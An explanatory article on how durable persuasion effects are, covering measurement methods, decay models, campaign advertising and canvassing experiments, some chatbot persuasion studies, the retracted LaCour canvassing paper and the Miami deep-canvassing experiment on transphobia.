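# How long attitude change lasts after persuasive conversations with people and with language models

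## What does it mean for a change of mind to last, and how is it measured?

Attitude change is a change in how a person evaluates something, and persuasion is the attempt to cause it through communication. Social scientists have run experiments on persuasion since the 1940s, mostly with films, advertisements and articles, and most of these experiments measured opinions only minutes after the message. Researchers began testing conversations later. In deep canvassing, a canvasser and a voter trade personal experiences on the doorstep for about ten minutes. In a debunking dialogue, a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) responds to the specific evidence a person gives for a conspiracy theory. Such conversations can change attitudes immediately. Whether the change lasts a month or a year is a separate question, which matters to campaigners, to people who worry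 about manipulation, and to researchers on AI debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge.

Researchers use "attitude" to mean a person's evaluation of a group, policy, candidate or act, which they usually measure on a rating scale. A belief is how true a person thinks a factual claim is, usually rated from 0 to 100. Someone may come to believe that immigrants commit fewer crimes than she had thought and still want the country to admit fewer immigrants, so researchers can't infer a change in attitude from a change in belief.

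### A changed opinion and a changed answer

Researchers see only people's survey answers, which can change even when their opinions don't. A participant who has just spent ten minutes hearing the case for higher taxes can guess what the researcher hopes to find, and may give that answer out of politeness. Economists call this an experimenter demand effect, and it seems to be smaller than one might fear. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson ran studies with over 12,000 people and told randomly chosen participants what the experimenters were looking for. This did not change the results. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth manipulated what participants thought the researchers wanted, and measured how much this could change behaviour in 11 classic tasks. Their bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, a unit that the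 next pages explain. A later review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (2026) by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. Still, 0.13 is not negligible, because some of the persuasion effects that remain after a month are hardly larger.

Memory is the other reason. Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, describe two ways people form opinions. Some people update a running judgement as they hear each argument, and they can retain that judgement after forgetting the arguments. Others store no judgement and, when surveyed, form one from whatever comes to mind. Just after a conversation, they draw on what was said, so their opinion may last only as long as they can easily recall the arguments. An effect that fades can still have been real. Hill and colleagues found that short-lived effects of advertising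 in the 2000 US presidential election carried over into votes.

A change of mind can also look more durable than it is if people remember their first answer and repeat it. Tappin and Hewitt (2021) tested for this in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*. They showed American adults where Donald Trump and Barack Obama stood on five policies. Half of the participants gave their opinions both immediately and three days later. The other half gave theirs only three days later, so they had no earlier answer to recall. The effect after three days was no smaller in the half who answered once.

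### An invented experiment

Suppose a town plans to open a shelter for homeless people, and researchers want to know whether a conversation raises support for it. They begin with a baseline survey in which residents rate the plan from 0 to 100, alongside questions on other subjects. They then randomly assign each resident to a conversation about the shelter or a placebo conversation about recycling. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in traits nobody measured. Canvassers knock on doors, and 1,000 people in each group talk to them. The researchers send everyone who talked a survey straight afterwards and another a month later.

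The recycling conversation is a placebo that identifies the people in the control group who would have opened the door. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, work through a case in which canvassers reach one person in five and move those they reach by 5 points. Without a placebo, researchers have to compare everyone on the two lists, and the average effect is only 1 point. Detecting it would take about 80,000 survey responses, against 3,200 if they could treat everyone in the treatment group. With a placebo, they can exclude people who don't open the door from both groups. They must still assume that the two conversations reach the same sort of people, that talking about recycling doesn't change opinions of the shelter, and that the same sort of people drop out of each group later. Broockman and colleagues also recommend combining several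 questions into an index, since answers to any single question fluctuate. In their own canvassing study, on abortion, baseline and follow-up answers correlated at about 0.5 for one question and 0.9 for the index.

Chatbot experiments don't have to account for people who never answer the door, so the control conversation can serve another purpose. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) had a chatbot try to move people towards the middle position on US support for Ukraine. The control group talked to a chatbot that discussed the same subject without trying to change anyone's mind. This comparison separates the effect of persuasion from the effect of merely thinking about Ukraine. However, the control chatbot was instructed to leave people more confident in their existing views. If those views became more entrenched, the persuasion would appear more effective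 than it was. There is little sign of this in Walter's figures, since the gap between liberals and conservatives in the control group did not change.

Back in the town, 700 people from each group answer every survey. Their average support for the shelter runs as follows.

| | Baseline | Right after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter conversation | 50 | 63 | 57 |
| Recycling conversation | 50 | 51 | 52 |
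| Difference | 0 | 12 | 5 |

The immediate effect is 12 points and the retained effect is 5. The retention ratio is the retained effect divided by the immediate effect, here 5/12, or 0.42. Both effects are measured against the control group, whose score rose by 2 points over the month, perhaps after a favorable story in the local paper. Without that comparison, the lasting effect would have appeared to be 7 points instead of 5.

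Both effects in the ratio have to come from the same people. Suppose the immediate effect among all 2,000 who talked was only 10 points. Dividing the later effect of 5 points by 10 gives a retention of one half, but that figure mixes people who came back with people who did not. Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, therefore estimates both effects only among those who answered both surveys. He also warns that the ratio compares averages and can hide what happens to individuals. If half of a sample moves at first and then moves back, while the other half moves by the same amount only later, the ratio is 1 even though nobody kept their initial change. Likewise, a ratio of 0.42 might mean that everyone kept a little under half of the change, or that about two people in five kept all of it and the rest kept none.

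### Reading the numbers

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often calculate a standardised effect, d, by dividing the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread around their average. If support for the shelter has a standard deviation of 30 points, the immediate effect is d = 12/30 = 0.4 and the retained effect is d = 0.17.

Percentages can also be ambiguous. A rise from 10 to 15 on a scale of 100 is a rise of 5 percentage points, but also of 50 percent. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) gives both figures when it reports that a conversation with the language model GPT-4o persuaded people 2.94 percentage points, or 41 percent, more than a written message from the same model. The message therefore moved people by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. The units are not always so clear.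 Walter reports a fall in polarisation of 20 percentage points, but the regression shows people moving 0.39 of a step closer to the middle of a seven-point scale, which is 6.5 percent of the six steps from end to end. The figure of 20 would make sense as a percentage of people's starting distance from the middle, if that was about two steps.

Every estimate also depends partly on chance in who was assigned to which group. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated so that if the study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the ranges would contain the true value. With 700 people in each group, the intervals in the shelter study extend about 3 points on either side of the estimate, from 9 to 15 for the immediate effect and from 2 to 8 for the retained effect. Because the second range excludes zero, researchers would call the retained effect statistically significant.

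A statistically significant effect at follow-up shows only that some of the original effect is left, but readers often take it to mean that most of it lasted. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of conversations with AI on political attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over 5 to 10 months, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The effect was still significant, though about 85% of it had gone. Readers make the opposite mistake when they take "not significant" to mean "gone". The effect of human persuaders in the same study fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, with an interval from −1.1 to 1.9, so about a quarter of the original effect could remain.

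To claim that an effect is undiminished, researchers have to test the difference between the first and later measurements, and the width of the interval around that difference matters too. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports this test. A guided dialogue with AI raised people's readiness to admit that they might be wrong by 0.187 on the study's scale, and the effect was about the same size 14 days later, with a retention ratio of 1.02. But the interval for the change between the two measurements runs from −0.092 to 0.091, so the effect could have shrunk or grown by about half.

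Ratios are even less certain, because both the immediate and the later estimate contain error. Tappin and Hewitt estimated retention after three days at 0.48, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.84. When the immediate effect is small, the ratio can become meaningless. A study that found an effect of 1 point at first and 0.5 points later would report that half the effect survived. If chance had made the first estimate 0.1, the ratio would have been 5, and if it had made it −0.5, the ratio would have been −1. In one of Coppock's 18 experiments, reminding people of their national or ethnic identity had a retention ratio of 0.99, which suggests that nearly all of the effect lasted. But the standard error was 1.14, so an interval of about two standard errors either way would stretch from below −1 to above 3.

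Pooling many studies to see how later effects depend on early ones can overstate persistence. If the treatment group happens to include more generous people than the control group, this inflates both the immediate effect and the follow-up effect, because the same people answer both times. *Why Fadeout is (Probably) Worse Than We Think* (Gilbert and Himmelsbach, 2026) re-analyses 60 studies of programmes for children's cognitive and social skills, where the usual method gives a persistence of 43 percent. The corrected figure is 33 percent if people's answers at the two dates correlate at 0.5, and 20 percent if they correlate at 0.9. The error is smaller in large samples.

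### Two shapes of decay

A retention ratio describes how much of an effect remains on one date. Estimating what remains on other dates requires a model of how the effect shrinks, and two simple models cover most of the discussion.

In the first, the effect shrinks by the same percentage every day. The effect after t days is E₀ × (½)^(t/h), where E₀ is the immediate effect and h is the half-life, the time the effect takes to halve. To fall from 12 points to 5 in 30 days, the shelter effect must shrink by 2.9 percent a day, which is a half-life of 24 days.

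The second model splits the effect into a part F that fades quickly, with a half-life of h days, and a part S that stays, so the effect after t days is S + F × (½)^(t/h). Hill and colleagues expect this pattern because most people form their opinions from recent memories, which fade, while a minority store a lasting judgement. Suppose 5 of the 12 points stay and the other 7 have a half-life of four days.

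| Days after the conversation | 0 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate of loss | 12 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| Fading part plus lasting part | 12 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The models give identical values for the two days when the town's researchers ran their surveys, but they differ on whether any of the change will remain when the shelter opens. A third survey would help to tell the models apart, and it would be more useful late than early. At day 10 the predictions differ by less than 3 points, which a study of this size could easily miss. At day 90 they differ by about 4. A fourth survey would test whether the two-part curve fits, since its three numbers (S, F and h) can be chosen to make it pass through almost any three falling points.

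Coppock ran such a test with newspaper opinion pieces on five policies. After 10 days, 52 percent of the immediate effect remained. If the effect had kept shrinking at that rate, 14 percent would have remained after 30 days, but he found 50 percent. He calls this pattern, a sharp drop followed by a flat stretch, a hockey stick. It is strong evidence against a constant rate of loss, at least for written arguments, but a flat stretch of 20 days is too short to distinguish a permanent effect from one with a half-life of, say, a year.

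Neither model allows an effect to grow. Psychologists have long discussed a "sleeper effect", in which a message has no effect at first but persuades people later, once they forget why they distrusted its source. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues note in *Dynamic Persuasion* (2025) that recent work has found it only in limited circumstances.

### Who comes back

Some participants stop answering before the later surveys. Baum and colleagues began one experiment with 7,393 respondents, had 4,926 a week later and 4,526 a week after that. Random dropout makes estimates less precise. If one kind of person drops out equally from both groups, the comparison is still fair but describes only those who stayed. Differential attrition, in which treated and control participants drop out at different rates or for different reasons, can make the comparison unfair. Broockman and colleagues give the example of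 phone calls in favour of Hillary Clinton that put Trump supporters off answering later surveys.

Dropout can create a large false effect. Suppose that the shelter conversation persuaded nobody but annoyed 200 of the 1,000 people who had it. Those 200, whose support averaged 20, ignore the follow-up. The other 800 average 57.5 and the control group still averages 50, so the researchers report a lasting effect of 7.5 points that is entirely due to dropout. Equal dropout rates would not rule this out, because 200 supporters of the shelter might have left the control group out of boredom.

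The baseline survey is the main defence against uneven dropout. If the treated people who came back already rated the shelter at 57.5 before the conversation, researchers can see that the conversation didn't produce that rating, and they can adjust for the difference. Tappin and Hewitt ran a similar check. Of the 92 people who left their study after treatment began, 63 had not seen the leaders' positions on foreign aid and 29 had. That imbalance may have been chance, but they repeated the analysis without the foreign aid question, and again with adjustments for background characteristics, and the results held.

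Even a complete follow-up can remind people what the researchers wanted. Researchers can address this with an obfuscated follow-up, a later survey that hides its link to the first study. Participants who don't connect the two surveys have no reason to answer in a way that pleases the original researchers. Walter ran one after the Ukraine conversations, an average of 29 days after the first survey. The invitation came from a different researcher account, the pages had a new header, layout and colours, and filler questions surrounded the question of interest. About 70 percent of the original participants took part, and the effect was still statistically significant. Hiding the link does not solve the problem of missing data, because researchers have only baseline answers for the roughly 30 percent who did not take part.

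## How quickly does persuasion usually fade?

When researchers follow up with people they have persuaded, they usually find that most of the change has faded within days or weeks. Psychologists noticed this in the 1960s and 1970s and began looking for ways to make opinion change last. Hill and colleagues review these laboratory studies and list several methods that often worked, such as repeating the message, having people write down their reactions to it, and delivering it in a gruff and stern voice. If lasting change took such measures in a laboratory, the effects of ordinary advertisements and leaflets seemed unlikely to last. Political scientists have since tested this in real campaigns.

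### Advertisements

*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) describes the first large experiment with paid political advertising, which took place in Texas in early 2006, when Governor Rick Perry was running for re-election. The researchers studied about $2 million of television and radio advertising for Perry. They randomly chose when the ads would start in 18 of the campaign's 20 media markets (areas that share the same local stations), and how often the television ads would run. The main television ad showed Texan landscapes, schools and doctors' offices while Perry talked about his pride in the state. Every day, interviewers asked randomly selected voters in each market whom they would vote for, without mentioning the ads. Because the ads started in different weeks in different places, the researchers could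 separate the effect of this week's ads from that of last week's.

J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, reports that television ads raised Perry's standing by an average of 4.73 percentage points in the weeks when they aired. In the following week, their effect on opinion was practically zero (−0.17 points). The radio ads had no significant effect. At full volume, the television ads would cost about $3 million a week, which J-PAL calculates as less than $5 for each voter persuaded, but their effect had vanished before the primary election in March.

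The Texas researchers compared whole weeks, so they could tell that the effect was gone after a week but not how many days it took to fade. Hill and colleagues tried to measure the loss day by day. They used pollsters' interviews with about 12,000 people at different times during the 2000 presidential campaign, and looked up which ads had aired in each person's area before the interview. The ads were not randomly assigned, so other campaigning in the same places could have distorted the estimates, although Hill and colleagues adjusted for some of it. They also found that the ads had no effect on the 7 percent of people who never watched television news. Other campaigning would probably have affected these people too, so this finding makes it more likely that the estimates reflect the ads.

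Per household viewing, an ad that aired on the day of the interview had 38 times the effect of one that aired in the previous six weeks. Hill and colleagues put the effect's half-life at about four days, but the estimate depends heavily on the type of curve they fitted to the data, with one curve giving two days and another 11. The curves that fitted best fall steeply and then flatten out, leaving between 5 and 10 percent of the effect after six weeks.

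In the 2006 races for governor, the Senate and the House of Representatives, the half-life was only one or two days, and Hill and colleagues found no sign of any effect after about five days. Few of these candidates had advertised early, so they could have missed a small lasting effect. The effects that faded faster were also larger at first. Hill and colleagues calculated how much a candidate would gain by reaching each household with two ads a day while the opponent reached it with one. A single day of this advantage would gain the candidate about 2.5 points that day in the 2006 races, compared with 0.5 in the presidential race. But the remaining effects of older presidential ads add up, so six weeks of the advantage would gain 2.9 points on election day in the presidential race, compared with 2.6 in the 2006 races.

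Education made a similar difference within the presidential race. Voters with less education shifted more at first than those with moderate education, but the shift faded sooner. A large immediate effect therefore doesn't mean that much of it will last. Hill and colleagues conclude that advertising can win votes only temporarily for candidates below the presidential level.

### Letters, calls and visits

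Campaigns also write to voters, phone them and knock on their doors. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising, and added nine new ones run with a national canvassing organisation. The new experiments increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold. In both the pooled and the new experiments, the average effect on which candidate people supported in a general election was zero.

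When campaign contact has no effect on election day, the persuasion can have faded or never happened, and Kalla and Broockman found examples of both. When campaigns contacted voters many months before an election and researchers measured opinions immediately, the contact often worked, but the effect had decayed by election day. When campaigns used the same tactics close to the election, they usually had no effect even immediately. This pattern appears across the whole collection of studies and within four studies where the timing varied. Only the early contact is evidence that persuasion fades, since the late contact usually had no effect to begin with. A campaign that tests a script in spring and surveys voters the next day could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the script wins votes.

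Kalla and Broockman attribute both results to what voters learn during a campaign. Early on, a canvasser may be the first person to tell a voter anything about a candidate. By autumn the voter has heard the arguments from both sides, and most people decide by party label. Contact was more persuasive in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where voters have no party label to go by.

Campaigns can occasionally change votes in a general election too, if they find voters who don't know that they disagree with the candidate they support. Kalla and Broockman give the example of Oregon's 2008 Senate race in *What Campaigns Need to Know*. A group that supported abortion rights surveyed voters to find people who shared its view, then wrote to tell them that the sitting senator did not. The letters changed votes, but few campaigns have an opponent whose supporters disagree with him on such an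 important issue, and few can identify those supporters individually.

### Effects that lasted longer

Newspaper opinion pieces had a more lasting effect. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018), the pieces lost half of their effect in ten days and almost none in the next twenty. The researchers recruited 3,567 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave most of them one of five published articles to read. All five argued for libertarian policies, such as a flat income tax or making passengers pay for the Amtrak railway. Reading took two to four minutes. On scales from 1 to 7, the articles moved opinion on their own subjects by 0.43 points (climate change) to 0.92 points (Wall Street), and they hardly affected opinion on the subjects of the other articles. Democrats moved by an average of 0.58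 points and Republicans by 0.88, so the articles persuaded more than just the people who already leaned toward these policies.

After a month, 69 percent of participants came back, and the researchers found no sign that the articles had affected who returned. The later surveys contained only questions, so participants had not been thinking about the arguments right before answering. Coppock and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 2,169 journalists, congressional staff, academics and other professionals, who might have had firmer opinions. The articles changed this group's views less, but still changed them on most subjects.

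These conditions favoured persuasion. Participants had agreed to read an article for a survey, whereas someone watching television can ignore an ad. They also read an argument supported by reasons, rather than an expression of a governor's pride in his state. They probably heard much less about railway funding in the following month than voters hear about presidential candidates in October.

Baum and colleagues tested how partisan news affects opinions on policies that divide politicians within each party. In their first experiment, people read a short article about legalising marijuana from either Fox News, a conservative channel, or MSNBC, a liberal one, while a control group read about grocery shopping. The Fox article moved opinion in the conservative direction by 0.13 standard deviations at first and by 0.21 two weeks later. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the increase could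 be due to chance. The MSNBC article had no clear effect at any point. Participants also read a second article after a week, often one they chose themselves, so the two-week result does not isolate the effect of the first article.

Two further experiments removed this complication. Participants read two articles or watched one video about breaking up large technology companies, then marked which of nine companies they wanted the government to break up. The table shows how many more or fewer companies they marked, on average, than people who had read or watched something about food.

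| | Right after | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Fox articles | 0.21 fewer | about the same |
| MSNBC articles | 0.17 more | 0.24 more |
| Fox video | 0.31 fewer | 0.11 fewer |
| MSNBC video | 0.49 more | 0.23 more |

After a week, only the two MSNBC effects were statistically significant. Baum and colleagues also combined a wider set of questions about technology companies into an index, and none of the four effects on that index was significant by then. The columns don't give a true retention ratio, because the first includes everyone who took part, but only 38 percent of people in the article experiment and 54 percent in the video experiment answered the second survey. The results show that a few minutes of partisan news can still affect some opinions a week later, but they are little help in estimating how much of the effect usually remains.

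Regular viewers see such clips repeatedly, which might make the effects last longer. Baum and colleagues found no reliable evidence that two articles did more than one, but they calculate that a proper test would need at least 12,000 people, even if the second article had as much effect as the first. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* reports a test with 2,588 people who received either one or three messages about climate change. A week later, 32 percent of the persuasion remained after one message and 83 percent after three. By eight weeks the difference had disappeared, and only 6 to 8 percent of participants remained persuaded.

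### Hearing the other side

An argument's effect can shrink because people forget the argument or because they later hear a counter-message, which argues for the opposite side. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied both causes in experiments published around 2010. Hill and colleagues describe one about urban growth, in which strong arguments changed people's opinions, but most of the change had disappeared 21 days later. The change lasted only among the few participants who scored highest on a test of how much they tend to think arguments through.

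Chong and Druckman also varied when people heard the two sides. When people heard opposing arguments together, the effects tended to cancel out. When days or weeks separated the arguments, most people leaned towards the one they had heard last, because the effect of the earlier one had begun to fade. People who have partly forgotten one argument are therefore more easily persuaded by the opposing one.

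Recent information can outweigh earlier information even when nobody is arguing for the other side. Hill and colleagues describe an experiment by Mitchell (2012) in which participants each week learned one new policy position of an invented candidate and then rated the candidate. Their ratings mostly followed the latest position rather than what they had learned in earlier weeks.

A counter-message does not necessarily reduce the effect measured in a controlled experiment. Suppose opponents of the planned homeless shelter put a leaflet through every door in town during the month after the conversations. If the leaflet lowers everyone's support by 4 points, the difference between the two groups stays the same. The difference shrinks only if the leaflet lowers support more among people who had the shelter conversation, perhaps because it rebuts what the canvassers told them.

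The difference can also shrink because the control group catches up. If the local newspaper prints the same arguments the canvassers used, people who had only talked about recycling may come to support the shelter too. The measured effect then disappears, even though nobody has forgotten anything or changed their mind back.

Election campaigns probably shrink the measured effect of persuasion even when voters remember what they were told. In the experiments Kalla and Broockman collected, campaigns contacted individual voters at random, so opponents could not have aimed their replies at those voters in particular. But by election day, contacted and uncontacted voters had lived through the same months of news and advertising. A voter who learned in spring that a candidate wanted to cut taxes would no longer differ from her neighbour once both had heard it on television. A retained effect of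 zero is therefore weaker evidence of forgetting in an election than on a subject people rarely hear about.

### How general is rapid decay?

The speed of decay varies considerably even within politics. Hill and colleagues review two studies of how reports of casualties in Iraq reduced Americans' support for the war. In one, the effect lasted about 30 days. In the other, they estimate from a graph that the effect took about 30 days to fall by half. That decay is several times slower than their estimate for presidential advertising.

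There is little evidence about longer periods. Hill and colleagues wrote in 2013 that most field studies of political persuasion did not examine how long the effects lasted, sometimes because they couldn't. In 2025, Baum and colleagues found that only a few experiments on partisan media had added a second survey, typically after a short interval (48 hours in one case). Some of the campaign experiments compared contact made many months before an election with opinions near election day. The longest of the other experiments described here, on climate messages, lasted ten weeks. Nearly all of this research comes from the United States, and apart from the experiments with calls and visits, it tested messages that people could only read, watch or listen to.

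Within those limits, persuasion usually fades quickly. After a month, a brief message retains between none and half of its immediate effect. The estimate of half comes from paid participants who read a whole article, and the lowest estimates come from election campaigns, where people keep hearing from both sides. A conversation that kept more than half of its effect for a month would therefore be unusual. An effect that was still large after several months would be even more unusual, since the early persuasion in Kalla and Broockman's collection had decayed by election day.

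## Do doorstep conversations reduce prejudice for months?

In December 2014, *Science* published *When contact changes minds* (LaCour and Green, 2014), which reported that canvassers in Los Angeles County had persuaded voters to support same-sex marriage. According to the paper, gay and straight canvassers both had large effects at first, but only the gay canvassers' effects lasted. A conversation of about 20 minutes with a gay canvasser supposedly left voters feeling warmer towards gay people for over a year. Newspapers covered the result widely, but *Science* retracted the paper five months after publishing it.

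### The retracted study

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla were graduate students at the time and admired LaCour's results. The Los Angeles LGBT Center, whose canvassers LaCour said he had studied, asked Broockman to evaluate a similar project in Miami. To plan the evaluation, he and Kalla went through LaCour's methods and data much more closely than an ordinary reader would. They had access to the data because LaCour had posted a dataset online, which few researchers did then.

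*Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) describes a pilot that Broockman and Kalla launched in May 2015. LaCour had reported that 12 percent of the voters he invited agreed to take his surveys, and that nearly 90 percent of those answered again later. Far fewer people responded to the pilot. Broockman and Kalla contacted the survey firm they believed LaCour had used, hoping to learn how it had recruited so many. The firm didn't recognise the project or the employee they asked for, and said it lacked the means to do much of the recruitment LaCour described.

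LaCour's participants had supposedly rated gay people on a feeling thermometer, a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Their first answers predicted their second answers almost perfectly, with a correlation of about 0.96, compared with about 0.5 for a single question in Broockman and Kalla's abortion study. The small changes between answers followed a perfect bell curve, and none of the thousands of participants strayed far from it. Real people also tend to choose round numbers, and many choose 50. LaCour's first survey had this cluster at 50 but his later surveys did not, as if someone had added a small random number to each of the first answers.

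The first answers in LaCour's data looked genuine, so Broockman suspected that they came from another survey. LaCour had taken his question's wording from the Cooperative Campaign Analysis Project, a national survey from 2012, and Kalla found a copy of its data in the files of an unrelated article. A statistical test found no significant difference between the two sets of answers. LaCour had described two samples from different parts of Los Angeles County, and both matched the national survey. Other surveys that used the same question did not match, and neither did the national survey's own respondents in California. Broockman and colleagues wrote that no single irregularity was proof. But drawing a random sample from the national survey and adding random noise would produce data with nearly all of these irregularities.

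Green saw the report on May 17 and asked *Science* to retract the paper two days later. McNutt's *Editorial retraction* (2015) gives the journal's reasons. LaCour's lawyer had confirmed that participants never received the payments described in the paper and that its funding statement was untrue. LaCour had also not produced the original survey data. He did not agree to the retraction. Green had worked only from files LaCour gave him, and Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025) quotes him calling his failure to check the original data "a serious mistake". Retraction Watch also covered LaCour's 23-page reply, in which he accused his critics of choosing the wrong variable and said that confidentiality rules had required the data to be destroyed.

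The retraction removed the evidence for lasting change but was not evidence against it. Broockman says in *Fighting Transphobia in 10 Minutes* (Chipman, 2016), an interview for Stanford's business school, that people thought the hypothesis had been disproved when it was only unproven. He and Kalla had spent months planning the Miami experiment, and they went ahead with it.

### Ten minutes on a doorstep

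The month LaCour's paper came out, Miami-Dade County passed a law banning discrimination against transgender people in housing, employment and public places. LGBT organisations feared a backlash, so the Los Angeles LGBT Center and SAVE, a South Florida group, sent volunteers and staff to talk with Miami voters. Opponents of such laws elsewhere had run advertisements that portrayed transgender women as a danger to girls in public toilets, and in November 2015 voters in Houston rejected a law after a campaign of this kind.

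The canvasser arrives unannounced, asks for a particular voter by name and introduces herself as a volunteer from SAVE. She tells the voter that he may have to vote on whether to repeal the law, and asks him to explain his views. She shows him a video with arguments on both sides, explains what "transgender" means and, if she is transgender, says so. Then she asks about a time when someone judged him negatively for being different. If he remembers classmates mocking his accent, for example, she encourages him to use that memory to understand what transgender people go through, a technique called analogic perspective-taking. At the end she asks whether and how the conversation has changed his mind.

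In these conversations, voters do much of the talking, mostly about themselves, whereas in most of the campaigns that Kalla and Broockman reviewed, they listened to canvassers' arguments.

### The Miami experiment

Broockman and Kalla reported the results in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). They invited registered voters by letter to take the first of a series of online opinion surveys, without mentioning the canvass. They then randomly assigned everyone who completed it, by household, to a conversation about transgender people or a placebo conversation about recycling. The later surveys contained dozens of unrelated questions and only a few about transgender people, so that participants would not connect the surveys with the visit.

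| Stage | Voters |
|---|---|
| Received an invitation | 68,378 |
| Completed the baseline survey | 1,825 |
| Came to the door | 501 |
| Answered after 3 days | 429 |
| Answered after 3 weeks | 399 |
| Answered after 6 weeks | 401 |
| Answered after 3 months | 385 |

The 501 people who came to the door were split between the two groups, so only about half of them talked about transgender people, although the paper's abstract gives the impression that all of them did.

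The conversations raised voters' ratings of transgender people by about 10 points on the feeling thermometer. For comparison, Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. Broockman and Kalla also combined several questions into an index of acceptance, and the treatment group scored higher on it than the recycling group in all four follow-up surveys. The conversations worked on registered Democrats and Republicans, and on people who began with more and less accepting views. Fifteen of the 56 canvassers were transgender, and the conversations worked with both transgender and non-transgender canvassers. LaCour had claimed that lasting change required a canvasser from the group being discussed, so the Miami results do not vindicate his paper.

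The effect was still there after three months, but the experiment can't show what fraction of the initial effect had survived, because the first follow-up survey took place three days after the visit. If part of the effect had faded as fast as Hill and colleagues estimated for presidential advertising, with a half-life of four days, 40 percent of that part would have disappeared before the first survey. Broockman and Kalla also warn that their four estimates are not strictly comparable, because slightly different people answered each survey and the index weighted the questions slightly differently each time. Their results do show that a substantial effect lasted from the third day to the third month, far longer than the effects of most campaign messages.

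It is less clear which voters the result applies to. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the voters invited ended up in the experiment, and people who fill in surveys from strangers and then open the door to a canvasser may be easier to persuade than their neighbours. For a campaign, selection by the survey matters more than selection by who opens the door, since canvassers can only talk to people who open the door anyway. But only 27 percent of the voters on the Miami list came to the door, so the effect averaged over the whole list would be less than 3 points.

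### The law and the opposing advertisement

Liking a group more doesn't necessarily lead people to support laws that protect it. Broockman and Kalla asked participants to rate their support for the Miami law from −3 to +3, and the conversations had made no difference at three days or three weeks. They suspected that many people in the recycling group did not know the word "transgender" and so didn't connect the law with a group they disliked. They wrote this explanation into a public plan before the six-week survey, then added a definition to the survey question. Support fell in the recycling group, and a difference between the groups appeared.

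In the same survey, participants watched one of three real advertisements against similar laws and answered the question again.

| | Difference in support | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks, before the ad | 0.36 | 0.04 to 0.68 |
| Six weeks, right after the ad | 0.40 | −0.04 to 0.84 |
| Three months | 0.30 | 0.00 to 0.60 |

The intervals, calculated from the test statistics in the paper, are wide. Broockman and Kalla describe the second and third differences as significant based on one-tailed tests, which check for a change in only one direction and so require less evidence. Both differences fall just short of significance by the usual standard. Their explanation for the missing effect in the first two surveys is plausible, and they committed to it before the survey that supported it, but they arrived at it only after those first two surveys had shown no effect. The evidence that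 the conversations changed opinions about the law is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they changed feelings about transgender people.

Broockman and Kalla conclude that the effect withstood the advertisement, meaning that the gap between the groups did not shrink. Like the leaflet against the homeless shelter, the advertisement lowered support by about the same amount in both groups, and both had returned to their earlier positions by three months. A real campaign would be a harder test, because voters would see such advertisements for weeks and hear their friends repeat them.

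### A larger test finds a smaller effect

Kalla and Broockman published three larger experiments in 2020, in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven places across the United States. The first experiment compared two versions of a conversation about unauthorised immigrants. In one, canvassers used only arguments. In the other, they used the same arguments, but canvasser and voter also told each other about relevant experiences, and the canvasser didn't judge what the voter said. The arguments alone changed neither people's feelings about immigrants nor their views on immigration policy. The second version reduced hostility by 0.08 standard deviations, and the reduction lasted at least four months. The other two experiments, on attitudes towards transgender people, gave similar results.

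That comparison is also evidence against the possibility that people were only being polite. All of these outcomes are survey answers, and de Quidt and colleagues' average bound on demand effects, 0.13 standard deviations, is larger than the whole effect. But the voters who heard only arguments also knew which answer the canvasser wanted, so if politeness had produced the effect, it should have shown up in their answers too. People who had exchanged personal stories may still have felt a stronger wish to please, but they would have had to keep feeling it for four months, towards a canvasser who would never see their answers.

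An effect of 0.08 is small. If voters are evenly split on a policy and their attitudes follow a bell curve, shifting everyone by 0.08 standard deviations toward the policy raises support from 50 to 53 percent. Canvassers would need about 31 conversations to gain one supporter, which is five hours of talking, plus the time spent at unanswered doors. If 90 percent of voters oppose the policy, 100 conversations would gain only one or two supporters. On the 0-to-100 scale in the homeless shelter example, where the standard deviation is 30 points, the average shift is 2.4 points.

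On that scale, the 10 points in Miami would be 0.33 standard deviations, about four times as much. Chance probably explains some of the difference. Only about 400 people answered each Miami follow-up, and the interval around the effect on the index of acceptance runs from roughly half the estimate to one and a half times it. Small studies with striking results also tend to overestimate effects, because a small study that happens to underestimate a modest effect usually finds no clear effect to report. Still, an effect a quarter as large would lie outside the Miami interval, so something else may also have differed between the studies.

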